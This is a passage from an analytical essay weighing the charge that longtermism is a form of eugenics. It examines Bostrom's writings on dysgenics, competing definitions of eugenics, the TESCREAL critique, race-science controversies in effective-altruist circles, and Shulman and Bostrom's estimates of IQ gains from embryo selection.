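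The chapter is about why evolution hasn't already provided enhancements that would be good for us. One answer Bostrom and Sandberg give is that evolution favors whatever leaves more descendants, while people value other things as well. Contraception is one example. In the footnote, they suggest that intelligence might be another, since people value it even where it goes with having fewer children. They don't predict a decline in intelligence or propose doing anything about birth rates. But they were less cautious than Bostrom had been in 2002. They wrote "many modern societies" where he had written "some places", and the footnote has no caveat about the Flynn effect or the slowness of evolution.

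Torres's best evidence for a racial reading comes from the American paper, one of the three cited. It reports that "nonwhites average more children and lower test scores", and argues that earlier studies missed the negative relationship partly because they left nonwhite people out. So part of the correlation that Bostrom and Sandberg cited comes from a comparison between racial groups. This doesn't show that they had race in mind, because scholars often cite a paper for a single result, and another of the three is about Japan and Sweden. But they should have noticed what the American result depended on and told their readers.

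Bostrom had dropped dysgenic pressures as a category by 2013, when he sorted existential risks into human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Permanent stagnation roughly replaces the 2002 paper's "crunches" category, and he divided it into collapse without recovery, a plateau, and repeated collapse.

Heredity comes up only in a note. Bostrom wrote that a collapse would be permanent only if something prevented recovery, and one of his three possibilities was that "the human gene pool irreversibly degenerates". He mentioned neither intelligence nor birth rates, and he may have been thinking of some other kind of genetic damage. Still, the note fits his reasoning in 2002, because slow genetic change has time to matter once technology has collapsed. He kept to his view about the present, saying in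 an undated remark that biological evolution is "not the main engine of change in the human condition" because social and technological development happen on shorter timescales.

When Bostrom and Sandberg revised their chapter with Matthew van der Merwe in 2021, they removed the footnote on IQ and fertility and its three sources. They gave no reason, but it can't have been the scandal over the email, which came later. They kept a joke that evolution might "have the last laugh" by making people want as many children as possible, which repeats the idea of *homo philoprogenitus* without the loss of intelligence. They also added a source for the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability, a review co-written by J. Philippe Rushton, a psychologist notorious for arguing that races differ genetically in intelligence. The correlation is not a claim about race, and they already had another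 paper to support it, so they could easily have left Rushton out.

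## Whether the charge carries over to longtermism

In Truthdig, Torres calls longtermism "eugenics on steroids". Bostrom's email can't establish that, because people can be longtermists without sharing his other opinions. Whether the description is fair depends partly on what "eugenics" means, and the people arguing about it use the word very differently.

### What counts as eugenics

Most people take "eugenics" to mean coercive state programs. In Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics*, Torres writes that the Nazis forcibly sterilized more than 400,000 people and that Japan had a compulsory program from 1948 to 1996. In this sense the charge is extremely serious, but very little supports it. In the transhumanist FAQ, Bostrom and his co-writers condemned the coercion of the old programs and wrote that transhumanists "strongly reject the racialist and classist assumptions" behind them. People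 can publish such a disclaimer and privately think otherwise, but Torres quotes no longtermist who seriously proposes forcing people to have children or not to have them. Yudkowsky came closest in 2012, when someone asked him to design a eugenics program and he described taxes and cash bonuses based on a child's expected value to society, though Torres grants that this was a fictional exercise.

Liberal eugenics leaves genetic selection or enhancement to parents' free choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014), its defenders say it differs from older eugenics because parents decide instead of the state, the child or family is supposed to benefit, different parents can pursue different ideas of a good life, and the science is better. Some of them accept the name "eugenics". Transhumanism is eugenic in this sense almost by definition, and the views on parental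 choice in Bostrom's apology put him close to it. But many bioethicists defend the same position, so the charge is much milder in this sense.

"Eugenics" literally means "good birth", and some bioethicists apply the word to any use of genetic knowledge in having children, including screening embryos for Tay-Sachs, a fatal childhood disease. Mother Jones (2026) reported that patients screen their embryos for extra chromosomes and single-gene disorders in 44% of IVF cycles. Under this broad definition, those patients are practicing eugenics too, so the term doesn't distinguish longtermists from them.

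Proving the charge in the broadest sense would therefore not justify condemning longtermists as though they wanted forced sterilization. Critics reply that the milder kinds of eugenics can turn into the coercive kind. Parents who choose freely, but share the same prejudices and fear of their child falling behind, might together produce much the same population as a state program. Fox (2009), in *The Illiberality of Liberal Eugenics*, argues that liberal principles can even lead to compulsion. Liberal states already require schooling and health care for the sake of children's autonomy, and the same reasoning would let them require safe genetic changes that improve general cognitive functioning. Fox regards this as an objection to liberal theory.

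Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who campaigns for genetic enhancement, agrees that avoiding coercion isn't enough. In *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, he imagines a government that pays light-skinned people to have children. The policy forces nobody and prevents no births, but he thinks it would clearly be wrong and eugenic. He suggests that eugenicists shared a belief that there is one standard of good traits and that society should spread those traits as widely as it can. This definition is more useful than the others here because it covers programs that work by bribery or social pressure without covering every couple who screen for a fatal disease.

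### The argument from origins

Torres traces longtermism to the biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted transhumanism and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Huxley hoped that humanity would start "consciously fulfilling its real destiny". Torres finds nearly the same thought in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, where Ord writes that keeping humanity forever as it is may "squander our legacy". Torres places the Extropians between Huxley and Ord. A year after Bostrom's email, the Extropians at MIT claimed in a pamphlet sent to new students that the university's women and underrepresented minorities were, on average, less intelligent than its other students.

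Gebru and Torres developed this history in a 2024 paper in *First Monday*. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that people will soon build a superhuman intelligence), cosmism (a close relative of Extropianism), rationalism (the community around Yudkowsky), effective altruism and longtermism. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes their distinction between a first wave of eugenics, which tried to influence who had children, and a second wave that relies on genetic technology. Gebru and Torres's paper is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. Its thesis, as summarized in *The TESCREAL Bundle* on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, is that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI come from Anglo-American eugenics.

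The history is largely accurate, but an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also worked out the statistics of correlation, and using correlation doesn't commit anyone to eugenics. The starting point of such a history is also fairly arbitrary. Torres begins the history of eugenics with Plato, while Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, says the desire for new capacities is as old as our species.

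Longtermism has another source, too, which Torres describes in Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*. Effective altruists wanted to help as many people as possible, and Peter Singer had persuaded them that a stranger's distance doesn't matter. Then they came across Bostrom's estimate that 10^38 people per century could live in our supercluster of galaxies, mostly as computer simulations. About 117 billion people have lived so far. The argument they built on this has three premises:

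- Future people matter morally, whenever they live.
- There could be vastly more of them than there are people today.
- What we do now can affect whether they exist and how well they live.

If all three are true, improving the long-run future is very important. None of them concerns genes, and the argument would work equally well if intelligence weren't heritable. People can reject the argument for other reasons, such as the belief that nobody can predict the effects of their actions that far ahead.

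The argument doesn't specify what a good future would contain. Bostrom's answer came from transhumanism, so in his 2002 paper he counted permanently losing the chance to become posthuman as an existential disaster. That judgment involves a standard of better and worse kinds of people. But a longtermist can drop that judgment, try to prevent extinction and the collapse of civilization, and leave later generations to decide what they want to become.

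In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan also doubts that the seven movements belong together. Brennan points out that Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths. Brennan grants that the two men share many assumptions, such as that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars, but only in the way that Democrats and Republicans share a belief in elections. Many effective altruists also worry about AI without being transhumanists. Torres has replied that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare don't count as "TESCREALists". This clarification is reasonable, but if people can belong to one of these movements without accepting the others, a racist Extropian pamphlet is weak evidence about longtermists.

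Brennan's essay *The TESCREAL Bungle* doesn't answer the eugenics charge itself. In the comments under the forum copy, Brennan explained that a passage on eugenics had been cut for flow and posted on a blog instead.

### The argument from attitudes

Torres also argues that longtermists share the old eugenicists' attitudes, starting with their interest in intelligence. Zoe Cremer, a critic of effective altruism, has described how members introduce one another as intelligent and treat the time of people thought to be brilliant as precious. Surveys of the community have sometimes asked for members' IQs. This culture is unattractive and may lead people to defer to the wrong leaders, but many universities have a similar one. Valuing intelligence in this way doesn't amount to a view about race or who should have children.

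The evidence about race is more serious. Scott Alexander, whose blog many longtermists read, wrote in a leaked email that "human biodiversity", the view that groups of people differ genetically in traits such as intelligence, was "probably partially correct". He asked the recipient never to tell anyone. Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu took figures linking IQ to poverty and crime from *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book whose co-author Charles Murray is notorious for his claims about race. Several leading longtermists appeared on Sam Harris's podcast after Harris had defended Murray on it.

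These examples differ a lot in strength. Alexander's email is good evidence of what he believed, because he wanted it kept secret. Sandberg and Savulescu cited the book for correlations between IQ and social problems, which isn't the same as endorsing its claims about race, though they could have found a better source. Appearing on a podcast proves very little about a guest's opinions.

Torres includes Singer because he and a co-author wrote in 1985 that "some infants with severe disabilities should be killed". Many disabled people find this appalling. One commenter under the forum copy of Brennan's essay pointed out that Singer was concerned with the welfare of the child and the family, and that many such children would never have had children anyway. Even if his position is therefore not eugenics, it is still open to the charge of devaluing disabled people. Wang (2024), in *Who gets to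 live in techno-utopia?*, puts disability rights at the center of his criticism of effective altruism, and the disability-rights objection doesn't depend on anyone's views about race.

The philosopher David Thorstad has written a series of blog posts on "human biodiversity", which he regards as the latest form of race science, and on its influence in effective altruism and neighboring communities. The series supports Torres's claim that the problem extends beyond Bostrom's 1996 email. It is harder to say how common such views are, because a collection of cases can't show what proportion of people hold them, and Torres accepts that some effective altruists and longtermists don't. Thorstad also criticizes longtermism itself, but in separate work and on grounds unrelated to race, such as how much good people can do by reducing existential risk.

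Longtermists can correctly answer that the argument about future people stays the same whoever believes it. Critics reply that longtermism is also a movement, with institutions, leaders and a picture of a good future. People deciding whether to fund it, work for it or let it influence governments need to know what its leaders are like. This matters more for longtermism than for most moral views because its premises leave open which risks deserve money and what kind of future is worth aiming at, and a person who thinks some races are less intelligent may decide these questions badly. The evidence about attitudes is therefore relevant to how far to trust particular longtermists, but it has almost no bearing on whether longtermism is true.

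### The argument from results

Torres claims that if powerful people in rich countries carried out the longtermist program, the outcome would be almost indistinguishable from what eugenicists wanted. Torres says societies would become more alike, liberty would suffer, and global inequality and white supremacy would get worse. Torres promised to make this case in a later article, but that article does not seem to have appeared. Truthdig lists *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the June 2023 article on TESCREAL, as the last in the series, and it is mainly about what AI's enthusiasts and doomsayers have in common.

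One of Brennan's readers tried to reconstruct the argument, saying that longtermists are willing to trade one group's interests against another's and have sometimes directed money away from the global poor to the comfort and productivity of people working on longtermist causes. Because the beneficiaries are mostly white and the people who lose out mostly aren't, the reader argued, the policy could end up favoring some genetic groups over others without anyone intending it. The reader stopped attributing this argument to Torres after someone explained that Torres probably meant transhumanism, but the argument still merits consideration. Nick Beckstead, a longtermist philosopher, gave it some support in his 2013 dissertation, where he suggested that saving a life in a rich country may matter substantially more than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries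 innovate more.

A policy based on Beckstead's suggestion could be very unjust, and the injustice would largely follow racial lines. It wouldn't be eugenics on any of the definitions above, since Beckstead was comparing economies and didn't claim that anyone had better genes. Brennan also replies that large funders in effective altruism divide their money between present and future people, and that a healthier and better-educated world would cope better with future dangers. This makes an unjust outcome less likely, but only if funders keep dividing their money that way.

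Savulescu's work connects catastrophe to eugenics in a different way. He and Ingmar Persson argued in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that climate change and weapons of mass destruction oblige us to research "moral bioenhancement", the use of drugs or genetic changes to make people less selfish and aggressive. Savulescu once argued that it should be mandatory. Neither argument depends on longtermism, because these dangers threaten people alive today. But anyone who thinks 10^38 lives a century are at stake has an even stronger reason to override parents' wishes, unless they also believe that some rights hold whatever the stakes. Longtermists who want to rule out compulsion therefore need to say that they accept such rights.

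In 2025 Torres's criticism shifted toward the replacement of humanity. Jacobin (2025) introduced an interview with Torres by describing a vision, popular in Silicon Valley, in which superintelligent digital beings replace biological humans. This prospect is frightening, and people can object to it without calling it eugenics. Digital beings have no genes, so the word applies only by analogy. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres (2025) also accuses Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind their warnings about AI. Even if they hope for a transhumanist future, that doesn't determine whether they are right that a superhuman AI would kill everyone.

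### The embryo selection paper

Critics have a more concrete case in a 2014 paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a researcher associated with FHI. Bostrom and Shulman asked how much parents could raise their children's intelligence by choosing among embryos.

A couple going through IVF has several embryos, and a lab can read the DNA of each one. Many genetic variants have tiny effects on IQ scores, so the lab adds up the estimated effects and the couple implants the embryo with the highest total. The expected gain over picking at random is roughly:

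*gain = k × 15 × √(R² / 2)*

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the genetic score can predict. The formula divides by two because siblings differ less than strangers do. The number k is how far above the average the best of several random draws usually lies, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

Shulman and Bostrom's figures correspond to an R² of 0.5, about the most a genetic score could achieve if half the variation in IQ comes from variants whose effects simply add up. Selecting the best of two embryos would then raise IQ by 4.2 points on average, the best of ten by 11.5, the best of 100 by 18.8 and the best of 1,000 by 24.3. Going from ten embryos to 1,000 therefore only about doubles the gain.

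Later estimates are lower. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the upper limit for the best of ten embryos at 9 IQ points, using the common variants that researchers could then measure. Mother Jones cites a 2019 calculation of 2.5 points for the best of five. By the formula above, that gain implies a score that predicts only about 4% of the variation in IQ.

Repeated selection would have much larger effects. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, explains that a lab would select the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. The lab could go through several generations in a fraction of the time one child takes to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom estimated a gain of less than 65 IQ points after five rounds of choosing the best of ten, and less than 130 after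 ten rounds. Torres quotes the second figure as "up to 130 points". It is an upper limit, and nobody knows what an IQ more than eight standard deviations above average would mean. The main obstacle is making working human eggs and sperm from stem cells.

Whether any of this is eugenics depends on the definition and on which technique people use.

| Meaning of "eugenics" | Parents choose once among their own embryos | A lab selects over many rounds |
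|---|---|---|
| A coercive state program | No | No, unless a state imposes it |
| Spreading one standard of good traits through society | Only if someone promotes it for that purpose | Very likely, since the lab needs one standard to select by |
| Liberal eugenics | Yes | Partly; parents may agree to it, but the lab makes most of the choices |
| Any use of genetics for a "good birth" | Yes | Yes |

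Repeated selection is harder to defend as parental choice than a single round. Ten rounds starting from one couple would cause severe inbreeding, so a lab would have to start with many donors, and the child would be only distantly related to most of them. The procedure would look a lot like a breeding program, although it would take place in a laboratory and without coercion.

Shulman and Bostrom were mainly forecasting. They expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years, and much larger ones if repeated selection became possible. But they were interested in how the technology would change society as a whole, and that interest is closer to the old eugenicists' concern than the language of parental choice suggests. They compared embryos, not races, and their calculation does not depend on the claim in Bostrom's email.

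### Enhancement as an answer to AI

Some longtermists have gone beyond forecasting. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, suggested in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that cloning scientists with Einstein's abilities, or engineering people to be better researchers, could keep technological progress going if the population shrank. Torres writes that the old eugenicists wanted to improve the "human stock", while longtermists like MacAskill would happily create a new "posthuman stock". MacAskill did value these researchers partly for what they would do for everyone else, but he was discussing a possibility, and he also suggested that machines could do the research.

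Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute trying to work out how to stop AI from destroying humanity, and concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to do it. According to Mother Jones, he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024 to argue for editing embryos' genes, partly in the hope that smarter people would solve the problem. Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan made a similar argument in 2023 and started a company, Bootstrap Bio, which has since run out of money.

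This is the closest that concern about existential risk has come to a program for raising human intelligence genetically. The argument depends on several premises that aren't part of longtermism, including that intelligence is what AI safety lacks and that genetic changes can provide enough of it in time. A child conceived in 2026 would be unlikely to do research before the late 2040s. Benson-Tilsen can accept that delay because he puts the chance of AGI turning against humanity by 2050 at only around 20%, but people who expect it much sooner have little reason to support his plan.

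The plan also fits awkwardly with what he says was wrong with eugenics. He writes in his essay that society shouldn't turn decisions about reproduction into collective goals "unless absolutely necessary", and that parents should choose for their child's sake. Saving humanity from AI is a collective goal. He could reply that parents would still decide freely and that any help with AI would be a side effect. That reply works as long as nobody presses parents to have clever children for humanity's sake, but the more urgent he believes the danger is, the harder it becomes to keep to that condition.
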